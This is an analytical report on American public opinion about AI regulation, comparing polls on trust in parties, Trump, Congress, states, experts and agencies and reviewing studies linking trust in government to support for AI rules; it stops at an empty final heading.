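People are more willing to choose a party on other subjects than on AI. In an October 2026 Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 37% trusted the Democrats more on the economy and 28% trusted the Republicans more, so 65% chose a party. On the cost of living, 62% chose one. In AP-NORC's poll, only 44% chose a party on AI, although the two pollsters may not have offered the same answer options.

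The Democrats' lead was also smaller on AI, at 2 points, than on the economy (9 points) or the cost of living (14 points). Kiley and colleagues found that Democrats had an 8-point advantage among registered voters in the race for the House of Representatives at about the same time. If people were simply naming the party they liked better, the lead on AI would probably be similar. Many voters seem not to have linked AI to either party yet.

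From February 17 to March 20, 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adult citizens whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 24% said she would have done about the same on AI regulation, a higher share than in any other area.

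On AI, 22% of both Democrats and Republicans expected no difference, compared with 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans on immigration, and 11% and 10% on the economy. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the center, thought either party could win voters over by convincing them that its approach to AI was right.

Most people still answered along party lines. 73% of Democrats said Harris would have been better on AI regulation, compared with 8% of Republicans. The center stresses that this 65-point gap was the smallest of any issue tested, but the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were only about 10 points wider. The question is easy to answer from party loyalty because it names two politicians whom most voters already like or dislike and concerns a presidency that never happened.

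The Annenberg survey also shows that dissatisfaction with policy need not benefit the opposition. Among Republicans, 53% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but only 8% thought Harris would have handled regulation better. So at least 45% wanted more regulation but did not think she would have handled it better.

### Whether voters are judging AI policy or Trump

Voters may give Trump low ratings on AI because they dislike what he has done about it, or because they dislike him and extend that opinion to a subject they know little about. If they are mostly repeating a general opinion of him, his rating on AI should be close to his overall rating, and the gap between the parties should be about as wide on AI as on other issues. If they are judging his policy, people who want similar things from AI policy should rate him similarly, whatever their party.

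The national figures fit the general explanation well. AP-NORC found 31% approval of Trump on AI, almost the same as the 30% overall approval that Pew found a few days later. *Most blame President Trump for higher prices* (Connelly, 2026) reported 39% approval of Trump on immigration and 71% disapproval on Iran in the same AP-NORC poll. His rating on AI falls between the two, although voters had heard far more about immigration and the war than about AI policy.

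Views within each party are a better test. The table shows the percentage of each party's supporters who gave each answer, with opinions about AI policy first and opinions about politicians last.

| Opinion | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety matters more than innovation in AI | *Trump and AI* | 80 | 73 | 7 |
| The government should regulate AI more strictly | International Business Times | 80 | 61 | 19 |
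| AI is developing too quickly | Labow | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 77 | 53 | 24 |
| Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 73 | 8 | 65 |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI* | 86 | 18 | 68 |
| Disapprove of Trump's overall performance | *Trump and AI* | 95 | 23 | 72 |

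Democrats and Republicans differ by 7 to 24 points about what should happen with AI, and by 65 points or more when the question names a politician. The gap on Trump's AI policy is nearly as wide as the gap on his presidency. Different opinions about AI could explain a gap of perhaps 20 points, but not one of 68. Most of it must come from feelings about Trump or from general beliefs about whether he can be trusted.

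The AI Policy Institute also asked whether Trump prioritized innovation or safety in AI. Among Democrats, 63% said innovation, 3% said safety and 34% weren't sure. Yet 86% of Democrats disapproved of his AI policy, so at least 23% disapproved without saying he prioritized innovation. Some may have objected to something else, such as data centers or his ties to technology executives. Many probably disapproved because they disapprove of nearly everything he does.

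Among Republicans, by contrast, only 40% approved of Trump on AI, compared with 77% who approved of him overall. Another 18% disapproved of his AI policy and 42% weren't sure, though fewer than 1% were unsure about his overall performance. If Republicans had been repeating their opinion of him, far more would have approved of his AI policy. The gap is more striking because the institute asked about his overall performance immediately before it asked about AI, which should have encouraged matching answers.

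Republicans are willing to criticize Trump on subjects they know from daily life. Ipsos found that their approval of his handling of the cost of living fell from 70% in January 2026 to 44% in September, while their approval of his overall performance fell from 86% to 73%. This makes it less likely that the 42% were hiding a clear objection to his AI policy, and many of them probably hadn't formed an opinion.

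The October Reuters/Ipsos result suggests that a few Republicans judge the administration's handling of AI separately from Trump's overall performance. About 33% of them thought his administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough, while only 27% did not approve of his overall performance in the Reuters/Ipsos poll two weeks earlier. If both figures are right, at least 6% of Republicans approved of Trump but criticized his administration on AI. That minimum is uncertain because polls usually include only a few hundred Republicans, which makes both figures imprecise.

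Independents are closer to judging Trump's AI policy separately from his overall performance. In *Trump and AI*, 32% approved of him overall and 15% approved of him on AI. Some of that difference again comes from people who weren't sure, but among independents with an opinion, approval was still lower on AI (23%) than overall (34%). Among Republicans with an opinion, approval was 69% on AI and 77% overall. A subgroup of about 330 people has a wide margin of error, but approval was lower on AI in both groups.

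Voters who know what Trump wants from AI also have reason to disagree with him. Among all likely voters in the institute's poll, 76% prioritized safety and 55% believed Trump prioritized innovation. The two groups must overlap, so at least 31% of likely voters thought his priority was the opposite of their own. Ortutay and Sanders noted that he had resisted slowing AI development for fear of losing ground to China. In AP-NORC's poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

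Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher quoted in their report, gave both kinds of answer. She objected to Trump's AI policy because he lets companies do what they want without regulating them. But she also distrusted politicians more generally, and didn't think the Democrats would do better, since "anyone back in Washington is weak" on helping people other than themselves.

There is little sign that voters cared enough about AI for their views on it to affect Trump's overall rating, rather than the reverse. In an August 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 47% of registered voters said the cost of living would be the most important factor in their midterm vote. The economy was still the nation's top issue in mid-November, according to Ipsos' *President Trump Approval Rating* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI, told reporters that AI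 was not most Americans' top issue and shouldn't be, according to 商傳媒.

People's general opinion of Trump therefore explains most of how Democrats rate him on AI, and much of the national result. It explains less about independents, and many Republicans have no opinion yet. Strong disapproval of Trump on AI comes mainly from people who already oppose him. Only 18% of Republican voters told the institute that they disapproved of his AI policy, so he risks little Republican support if he weakens a safeguard. But 42% of Republicans are undecided, and a serious accident or a change of position by a leader they trust could shift their opinion quickly.

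### What pollsters have rarely asked

There is little direct evidence of how voters rate Congress on AI. The October Reuters/Ipsos poll measured whether people thought Congress took the risks seriously, and general surveys measure overall trust in Congress, but neither shows whether people think it could write a good AI law.

Polls about the parties are a poor substitute for polls about the president or Congress. Voters who prefer the Democrats on AI may be thinking of a future president, the party's members of Congress or a governor. Those who trust neither party may still trust their own senator, or a committee where both parties work together.

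None of these polls reports a rating for any federal agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce Department or the National Institute of Standards and Technology, although agencies would carry out most federal rules on AI. A question about "the Trump administration" includes agencies in principle, but most respondents probably think of Trump and his senior officials.

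## Whom people would choose to regulate AI

More people choose independent experts to regulate AI than any other option when polls list them. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an October survey that let people choose up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Nearly half (48%) chose independent experts outside both the government and the AI industry. A new federal AI agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drew 33%, AI companies 21%, and an international organization, such as one run by the United Nations, 21%. The remaining option, trusting none of them, drew 17%. Navigator is a progressive polling project that advises campaigners on their messages.

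Fox News asked a similar question in December 2025, but it accepted only one answer and didn't offer experts as an option. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reported that 28% of the 1,001 registered voters chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten thought nobody should regulate AI.

The tech industry came first largely because the list split the government into three options, which together drew 61%, more than twice the industry's share. Congress and the president drew a combined 35%, compared with 26% for the states. If Fox News had offered "the federal government" as a single option, that option might well have come first, although some people may have chosen Congress to keep AI away from the president.

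The table compares five polls that asked about more than one possible regulator. Figures are percentages, and a dash means there is no figure for that group.

| Poll | What people were asked | Experts | Federal government | States | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fathom, August and September 2025 | Whom they trust to govern AI | 56 | 35 | – | 50 |
| Balara, December 2025 | Who should regulate AI (one answer) | – | 35 (Congress 24, president 11) | 26 | 28 |
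| Balara, May 2026 | Who should have "a great deal" of responsibility | – | 51 | 39 | 54 |
| Whittaker, July 2026 | Who is best suited to regulate AI and other technology | – | 30 | 21 (with local) | – |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Whom they most trust to regulate AI (up to three answers) | 48 | 33 (new agency) | – | 21 |

Fathom (2025) interviewed 2,036 people. The nonprofit promotes having independent private organizations check AI systems, so a high figure for experts helps its case. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) covers a later Fox News poll that asked about each body separately. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters for Third Way, a center-left think tank, and concludes there is no consensus on who should regulate technology.

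Support for companies ranges from 21% to 54%, mostly because the questions differ. Someone can hold a company responsible for making its products safe without wanting it to write the rules. When likely voters were asked in June 2026 to choose between safety standards led by companies and by the government, 24% chose companies and 62% chose the government, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). The 24% is close to the 28% who chose the tech industry in the December Fox News poll, so about a quarter of voters may prefer that the industry regulate itself.

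Even those voters may not think well of the industry. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reported that 52% of voters saw Big Tech as the greater threat to the country's future, while 47% said big government. In 2019, 35% had named the tech companies and 58% the government. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reports a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans about data centers, in which 71% did not trust big tech companies at all to act in society's best interest on the subject, and 59% said the same of the national government. These results are hard to reconcile with Fathom's survey, in which 50% trusted tech companies, but the wording and subject may partly explain the difference, since "big tech" sounds less flattering than "tech companies" and data centers are especially unpopular.

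### Washington or the states

Polls appear to contradict each other most directly on whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked adult citizens in February and March 2026 which of the two should take the lead, and 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose state governments, and 33% were not sure (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) seems to show the opposite. The memo collects dozens of polls and comes from a consumer advocacy group that opposes preemption. According to the memo, 53% of likely voters trusted state and local leaders more than "politicians in Congress" to regulate AI appropriately. A separate bullet point reports that voters trust the states over the federal government by more than three to one.

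The memo attributes both claims to one poll by Echelon Insights for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online. Mahoning Matters' *Trump budget bill would ban AI regulation* reports that 53% trusted state and local leaders more and 15% trusted federal lawmakers more. That is a ratio of about 3.5 to one, which is almost certainly the source of "more than three to one", so a reader could easily mistake the memo's two claims for separate results.

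Accounts of the poll also describe the federal side differently. Creative Collaboration's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act contains a very unpopular AI provision* (2025), a republished Mashable article, calls it "politicians and regulators in Washington, D.C.", which would include federal agencies as well as Congress. The article also says the poll surveyed registered voters rather than likely voters.

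The results of the two surveys are almost mirror images.

| | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Echelon Insights for Common Sense Media |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Which level should take the lead on regulating AI | Whom people trust more to regulate AI appropriately |
| Federal side | "The federal government", 52% | Politicians and regulators in Washington, 15% |
| State side | "State governments", 15% | State and local leaders, 53% |
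| Neither answer | 33% | 32% |
| Respondents | 1,330 adult citizens, February and March 2026 | 1,022 registered voters, May 2025 |
| Margin of error | 3.5 points | 3.4 points |
| Sponsor's interest | University research center with no campaign on the subject | Campaigning against a ban on state AI laws |

The sponsor's interest in the result deserves some weight. Common Sense Media announced the results in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) while the Senate was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the group had just led 77 organizations in opposing. The poll also asked voters whether they agreed with statements such as "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". If those statements came before the question about trust, they could have raised the figure for the states.

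But wording can explain most of the difference without any sponsor bias. Annenberg asked which level of government should lead, which leaves room for the other to play a part. Echelon asked people to compare officials, and apparently called the federal ones "politicians". It also grouped local leaders with the states, and the Weidenbaum Center's 2026 survey found that Americans trust local government much more than Congress.

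A voter could give both answers without contradicting themselves. AI companies sell the same product in every state, so one set of national rules may seem sensible even to someone who thinks more highly of their governor than of anyone in Washington. Neither survey measured how many people would give both answers, but if opinion didn't change between the surveys, the share could be anywhere from 5% to 52%.

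Democrats' answers are better evidence that people separate the two questions. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 74% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. At about the same time, Annenberg found that 57% of Democrats wanted the federal government to take the lead. At least 31% of Democrats must therefore have wanted federal leadership while doubting the government's ability. Republicans had more confidence in the government with Trump in office, but only 47% of them chose federal leadership. The same share of each party, 15%, chose the states, but more Republicans were unsure.

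People also distinguish between trust and authority when they choose between the president and Congress. People trusted the presidency slightly more than Congress in the Weidenbaum Center's survey. But voters preferred Congress over the president to regulate AI by 24% to 11% in the December Fox News poll, and by 49% to 17% in TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025). Many people may believe that making rules is Congress's job, even if they think Congress does it badly.

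### Opposite headlines from the same week

In November 2025, as Congress debated whether to preempt state AI laws, two groups on opposite sides of the issue published polls within days of each other. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, commissioned Morning Consult to survey 1,978 registered voters. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, commissioned a survey of 2,257 likely voters.

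TechNet, a trade association, asked voters to choose between two policies, "even if neither is exactly right". A single national development policy for AI was the choice of 71%, while 29% chose to have 50 states each mandate their own policies. Voters could not choose national rules that states could add to. Earlier in the poll, TechNet had asked them how worried they were that China could be winning the AI race. It then presented more arguments against state laws and repeated the choice, and support for a single policy rose to 75%. TechNet listed the 75% figure first in its summary.

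Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) reported that 52% of respondents thought states should be allowed to make their own AI laws, while 35% thought they shouldn't. On another question, 53% chose a minimum federal standard that states could add to, and 34% chose a single national standard that states could not exceed. The poll began with warm-up questions, including one on whether large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy.

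Democrats preferred the federal minimum by 61% to 24%, while Republicans preferred the single standard by 46% to 38%. But Republicans had supported letting states make their own laws by 47% to 41% earlier in the same survey, so their opinions on this are probably not very firm.

The two polls' results are more alike than their headlines. In TechNet's survey, 70% agreed that national standards would be crucial and could still let states address their own residents' concerns. Demand Progress found a majority for much the same arrangement. In the Common Sense Media poll, 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. A trade group and two campaigning groups all found majorities for combining state and federal regulation, so this probably describes public opinion better than a preference for either alone.

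According to TechNet's summary, most voters also agree that state and local authorities "should not set security standards" for AI. The question was about "national security standards", which few people would expect a state to set. It also included a second claim, that these authorities might lack the knowledge to find security vulnerabilities. The 68% who agreed may have doubted the states' competence or just thought that national security is a federal responsibility.

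Attitudes to preemption also depend on whether federal rules exist. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 50% said states should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation. Another 20% would let states set their own rules without that condition, so 70% in total would let states act while there is no federal law. Another 16% would not let states regulate AI at all.

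Public Citizen's memo contains another three-to-one result, which is easy to confuse with the one about trust. In a November 2025 YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, 57% opposed using a military spending bill to block state AI laws and 19% supported it. The institute's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) had reported a similar margin against an earlier proposal. These polls measured opposition to particular bills. Someone who opposes a ban on state laws, or attaching one to a military bill, may still want the federal government to lead.

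### Whether people accept experts while distrusting politicians

Most voters support government safety testing when told that experts would do it. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute told 1,007 likely voters that the federal government had been working with major AI companies to let government experts test the most advanced models before release. It gave them one argument for testing, that it could catch serious risks, and one against, that it could give the government too much influence and slow American AI. Of these voters, 59% supported testing and 23% opposed it.

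In the same poll, 65% of people, including 70% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans, said the review should be required, while 22% said it should be voluntary. A required review would give substantial power to a government that most people doubt. However, the institute campaigns for stricter rules, and its detailed description of the risks, including bioweapons and nuclear attacks, may have raised support.

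Support for testing by government experts was higher among Republicans (65%) than Democrats (56%), although on other questions Democrats usually support AI rules more than Republicans do. Democrats may have assumed that the testers would answer to Trump, even though they were described as experts.

The AI Policy Institute didn't vary the description of the testers, so its poll can't show how much the word "experts" mattered. A pollster could test this by asking half the sample about government experts and the other half about "the Trump administration", and leaving everything else the same.

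A second poll, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), surveyed 750 Republican voters in May 2026. Morning Consult conducted it for the group, which lobbies for AI safeguards. Asked about a new AI system that national security experts had found could enable serious cyberattacks or biological harm, 81% thought the federal government should be able to hold it back until the risk was dealt with, and 8% disagreed.

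The question is easy to agree with because the experts have already found the danger, and all that remains is whether to act. In a real case, people would dispute whether the evidence was good enough, who had picked the experts and how long the delay could last. ARI had also told respondents earlier in the survey that Trump was considering government testing and had called for some safeguards. About 76% of them supported the testing plan, compared with 65% of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's poll. That poll did not attribute the idea to Trump and included an argument against it. The difference is a reason to treat the 81% as a high estimate.

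Republicans in the ARI poll also favored using testers from outside the government. About 85% supported requiring independent audits of advanced AI companies, and 71% said the law should require independent security testing for the most advanced systems. In a 2025 Gallup survey of all adults, cited by Public Citizen, 72% said independent experts should conduct safety tests of AI products.

Together, these results suggest that many people who distrust politicians will accept testing by experts. They are weaker evidence that people trust any particular panel of experts. The phrase "independent experts" is appealing because each respondent can imagine the experts they would choose. A real panel would have named members, some with past jobs at AI companies or known political views, and would have to make unpopular decisions.

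### Support for a new agency

The share of people who favor a new AI agency depends heavily on whether the question offers alternatives. In Navigator's survey, only 33% put such an agency among their three choices. But MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reported that 74% of voters in a Harris poll for a Harvard research center wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. In an August 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, cited by Public Citizen, 56% supported a federal agency for AI. In *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*, Baeza Garcia (2026) described strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a safety test designed by the government.

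Someone who ranks independent experts above an agency may still approve of the agency because they think it is better than nothing. The word "bipartisan" probably also raised support in the Harris poll, since it reassures voters that the other party would not control the agency alone.

Opinions on international regulation show the same pattern. Only 21% of Navigator's respondents included an international organization among their choices. But the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that 74% wanted the United States to work toward a treaty banning weapons that fire on targets autonomously, with a UN agency to monitor and enforce it. People who would not choose an international body to regulate AI in general may accept one for a specific task, especially if they already support the rule it would enforce.

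### How independent an expert body can be

One objection to these results is that experts could not regulate AI without politicians. Congress would have to create the regulator, give it the power to demand test results or block a release, and in most cases approve its budget every year. Under the Constitution, only the president, the courts or the heads of departments can appoint officials who exercise significant federal power, and the Senate must confirm the most senior. No American law could therefore fully satisfy people who want experts "outside the government" to regulate AI.

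Private auditors would avoid some of these problems. But a law would still have to make companies submit to audits, and officials would have to decide which auditors qualified. If companies chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors would have a reason to be lenient.

Supporters of expert agencies can reply that lawmakers know how to partly insulate an institution from the politicians who create it. They can give its leaders long, overlapping terms, reserve seats for both parties and let it raise its own money. Governors of the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, serve terms of up to 14 years, and the Fed covers its costs from its own income rather than annual budgets from Congress. Over time, such an institution can build a reputation separate from that of the politicians who created it.

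The federal courts offer some evidence for this reply. Presidents nominate federal judges, the Senate confirms them and Congress funds the courts, but judges keep their jobs for life. Gallup's 2025 survey found much more trust in the judicial branch than in the legislative branch. However, trust in the courts also fell to a record low in 2026, so life tenure did not protect them from the general decline. Courts also differ from regulators in other ways that could affect trust, such as their age and their public hearings.

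Pollsters use the FDA as a model for AI regulation more often than any other agency. A question in the AI Policy Institute's June poll compared safety review of advanced AI with the review of new drugs, and 68% preferred a formal review before release, while 20% preferred light-touch oversight. In the ARI poll, 50% of Republicans chose an FDA-style review, but the main alternative was that the government must approve AI systems before release. Both options involved government control, so the result is weak evidence of how much control Republicans want.

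People clearly like the idea of testing a dangerous product before anyone can sell it, but that doesn't mean they trust the FDA. None of these polls asked respondents to rate the FDA or the Federal Reserve. The FDA is less insulated from the president than the Federal Reserve is, since the president can dismiss the FDA commissioner at any time.

Legal protections may not last either. By law, no more than three of the Federal Trade Commission's five members can belong to one party. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members, although the law allowed a president to remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In August he tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. A new AI agency would face the same pressure without a long record it could use to defend itself. Until it had made some decisions, voters in the opposing party would have to judge it mostly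 by the president who appointed its leaders.

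## Whether trust changes support for AI rules

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, and the share who do probably changed little during 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In February and March, 65.4% said too little, and in June and July, 67.9% did. In each survey, 8% said too much.

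The 2.5-point rise could easily be due to chance, since the center's 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −2.1 to +7.2 points. The interval is wide partly because the center calculated it as if two separate groups had answered, although 1,241 of the 1,320 people in the second survey had also taken part in the first. Comparing each person's two answers removes the chance differences between samples. Among these 1,241 people, the share rose by 3.4 points, with an interval of −0.3 to +7.1, which only just includes zero. Demand may have risen slightly, but the surveys don't establish that it did.

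In the same surveys, opposition to building data centers in the respondent's own area did rise, from 48.9% to 60.6%, with an interval of +6.9 to +16.6 points for the change. A shift of that size in demand for AI regulation would have been just as easy to detect.

Balara reported on a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, in which 40% said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulations and another 37% said it was very urgent. Voters aged 65 and over were more likely to see it as urgent (84%) than those under 30 (69%). When asked what regulation should prioritize, 80% chose protecting the public and 19% chose promoting innovation. Republicans (77%) were almost as likely as Democrats (83%) to choose protection. The urgency figures are a little harder to interpret, because voters who want Washington to override state AI laws could also call the matter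 urgent.

Many Americans want more AI regulation and few trust the government, but this doesn't show whether distrust lowers support for regulation, raises it or has no effect. If more people trusted the government, the share wanting more regulation might be 80% or 55%. Political scientists and economists have developed some theories that predict distrust lowers support and others that predict it raises support.

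### How distrust could raise demand

People in countries with corrupt governments often want more government intervention. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) suggests this may be because people who distrust businesses prefer corrupt regulation to none at all.

They made the argument with a simple mathematical model. Each person in it is either "civic" or "uncivic", and anyone may start a business that earns its owner between 0 and 1. A civic person's business harms nobody, but an uncivic person's business does damage of *e* to society, for instance through pollution or dangerous products. Because *e* is greater than 1, the damage always exceeds what the business earns. Citizens then vote on whether officials should control who may start a business.

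The officials come from the same population as the applicants and can't tell which of them are civic. A civic official turns everyone away to be safe. An uncivic official demands a bribe, which only uncivic applicants are willing to pay. The most profitable bribe is 1/2, so an uncivic applicant pays only if the business will earn more than that.

Let *α* be the share of people who are civic. Without regulation, everyone starts a business, and society's net output is 1/2 − (1 − *α*)*e*, ignoring a tiny bonus the model gives civic owners. With regulation, a business opens only when an uncivic applicant with a profitable idea meets an uncivic official. Net output is then ((1 − *α*)²/2) × (3/4 − *e*), where 3/4 is the average earnings of the businesses that open.

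If *e* is 1.5 and nobody is civic, net output is −1 without regulation and −0.375 with it. Every official takes bribes, but the bribes keep out half of the harmful businesses, so people are right to want regulation. They would be better off still if the state stopped all private business, which would bring net output to zero, so they want even more control than they have. If *e* is still 1.5 but 90% of people are civic, net output is 0.35 without regulation and roughly zero with it, so people vote against regulating. At this value of *e*, the two options are equally good when about 63% of people are civic.

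The distrust in this model is mainly distrust of other people and of business, and the evidence is consistent with that. Across 57 countries, the share of people who say "you need to be very careful" in dealing with others explains about a third of the variation in the number of steps needed to open a business legally, although the pattern disappears among poor countries.

Aghion and colleagues also compared individuals, using more than 60,000 people's answers to an international survey. On a 10-point scale of support for giving the government more responsibility, people with no confidence in major companies scored about 0.20 higher than others of similar age, sex, education and income in the same country. People who distrusted others in general scored 0.16 higher. People with no confidence in civil servants scored only 0.03 higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

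In former communist countries, people who distrusted the government were more likely to support government control. They were 3 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy, while people who distrusted foreign companies were 8 points more likely to prefer one.

Applied to AI, the theory predicts that people who distrust AI companies will want regulation, even if they expect the government to do it badly. It gives less reason to think that distrust of the government alone increases demand for regulation. The differences between individuals were also small, and the researchers studied business permits, wages and economic systems rather than safety rules for a new technology.

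### When a policy asks for sacrifice

The political scientist Marc Hetherington reached a less encouraging conclusion for supporters of regulation. In *Why Trust Matters* (2005), he argued that American policy had moved to the right since the 1960s even though the public had not become more conservative. He attributed the shift to people's loss of faith in the federal government, which would have to run most progressive programs.

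Support fell for welfare, food stamps and programs aimed at racial minorities. Most voters pay for these programs without expecting to benefit directly, so they need to trust that the government will spend their money well. Trust matters less for a program like Social Security, because most people expect to receive a pension from it.

A later version of the argument is about sacrifices of principle. Hetherington and his co-author Thomas Rudolph told Sides (2015) that liberals who trusted the government during George W. Bush's presidency were much more likely than other liberals to support the war in Iraq. Conservatives tended to favor military action anyway, so supporting it didn't require them to sacrifice a principle. Similarly, *Political trust, ideology, and public support for tax cuts* reported that trust raised support for tax cuts, but only among liberals. Steinmo, Tuxhorn and D'Attoma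 (2019) noted that some policies, such as tax increases, require both kinds of sacrifice at once.

Hetherington and Rudolph also argued that low trust eroded support for two of President Obama's main policies, health care reform and government spending to revive the economy. Trust was unrelated to support for tax cuts with the same economic aim. In the interview with Sides, they said this gave Republicans an advantage in negotiating the final package, which led to more tax cuts in it.

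Many of the AI rules that pollsters describe, such as safety tests for the most advanced models, require no obvious sacrifice from the person answering. Hetherington's original argument implies that trust will matter little for such a rule. It should matter more for a rule that makes AI products more expensive, delays a medical tool or takes away software that people use at work.

The later version implies that trust will matter most among conservatives who dislike regulation in principle. Those conservatives now trust the government more than they did under Biden, because people trust it more when their own party holds the presidency. If a Democrat won the presidency, their trust would probably fall, and their support for federal AI rules might fall too.

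Both theories can apply to the same person. A voter might want AI regulation because she distrusts AI companies, but resist paying for it because she also distrusts the federal government.

Some people in focus groups held by Engagious, a company that tests political messages, seemed to think roughly this way. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), conservatives in July and August reluctantly accepted government regulation after hearing about AI's risks. They were more receptive to specific measures, such as requiring companies to report dangerous incidents, than to "more regulation" in general, because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them incompetently, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators.

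Engagious used the focus groups to look for the most persuasive case for AI safety rules, and a few groups can't show how common these views are. Still, the discussions suggest that distrust may affect what kind of rule people want more than whether they want one.

### Two studies of trust and AI rules

At least two academic studies have tested whether trust in government is related to support for AI rules, and they reached different conclusions. Bullock and colleagues analyzed an online survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. They measured trust in government by averaging the answers to three questions: how much people trusted governments as one part of AI systems, whether governments could effectively enforce regulations on AI development, and whether they had the power to regulate it.

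They also measured support for two kinds of policy on seven-point scales, where 4 is neutral. The first was slowing AI development through public campaigns or government regulation. The second, stronger kind was banning AI that is smarter than humans, data centers large enough to train it, and sentient AI. Average support was 4.8 for slowing AI and 4.7 for bans.

The researchers used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one characteristic among people who are similar in other measured ways. They controlled for age, gender, race, income, education, political orientation, how often people encountered AI, trust in AI companies and technologies, and perceived risk. Because people who supported slowing AI usually supported bans too, they estimated both relationships together, which makes the estimates more precise.

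The table shows the main results. The correlations are the relationships before any adjustment. Each coefficient shows how many standard deviations support rises when the characteristic on the left rises by one standard deviation. A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread.

| Characteristic | Correlation with support for slowing AI | Coefficient for slowing AI | Coefficient for bans |
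| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in government (three questions) | −0.05 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in government (one question) | −0.28 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.14 | 0.05 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.46 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

On the three-question measure, people with more trust in government supported both kinds of policy more strongly, but the relationship was fairly small. Trust one standard deviation higher, or about 1.6 points on the seven-point scale, was associated with about a quarter of a point more support for slowing AI. The coefficient for perceived risk was three times as large as the one for trust in government for slowing AI, and almost five times as large for bans. The coefficient for trust in AI companies, 0.05, was too small to distinguish from zero.

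Before any adjustment, however, people who trusted the government more were no more likely to support slowing AI, and they were less likely to when trust was measured by the single question. This is because people who trusted governments on AI also tended to trust AI companies (a correlation of 0.68) and AI technologies (0.62), and people who trusted the companies and technologies saw less need for rules.

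Figures from Bullock and colleagues allow a rough breakdown of the −0.28. Before they added perceived risk, the coefficients were 0.09 for the single question on trust in government, −0.21 for trust in companies and −0.38 for trust in AI technologies. Trust in government itself contributed 0.09, its link with trust in companies contributed −0.14 (0.68 × −0.21), and its link with trust in AI technologies contributed −0.24 (0.62 × −0.38). These add up to −0.29, and the other controls and rounding can account for the difference.

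So the positive result applies to people who trust the government more than others do but trust AI companies and technologies just as much as others do. If Americans came to trust institutions in general more, support for slowing AI might not rise, and it could fall.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a much larger survey from December 2025. It covered 14,239 adults, 2,012 of them in the United States and the rest in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.40 among Americans and 5.28 overall. Respondents also rated their confidence in their national government, without any mention of AI.

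Lundgren and Tallberg controlled for country, age, gender, education, income, occupation, ideology, knowledge of AI, perceived risk and trust in technology companies. People with high trust in their government scored 0.123 points higher on support for regulation than people with low trust, with a standard error of 0.079. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.28. Because it includes zero, the researchers concluded that trust in government doesn't shape support for AI regulation.

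The interval also includes a difference of a quarter of a point, so there may still be a relationship. Any relationship is probably small compared with the one for perceived risk, since people who saw AI as a high risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as a low risk.

In the survey, people with high trust in technology companies scored 0.13 points higher than those with low trust, although the confidence interval again includes zero. This doesn't support the prediction that people want AI regulation because they distrust business. Bullock and colleagues found the opposite for slowing AI, and the difference in what was asked may explain why. Someone who trusts AI companies can agree that AI needs some rules, especially as several of the companies say so, but still oppose slowing it down.

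### Why the studies disagree

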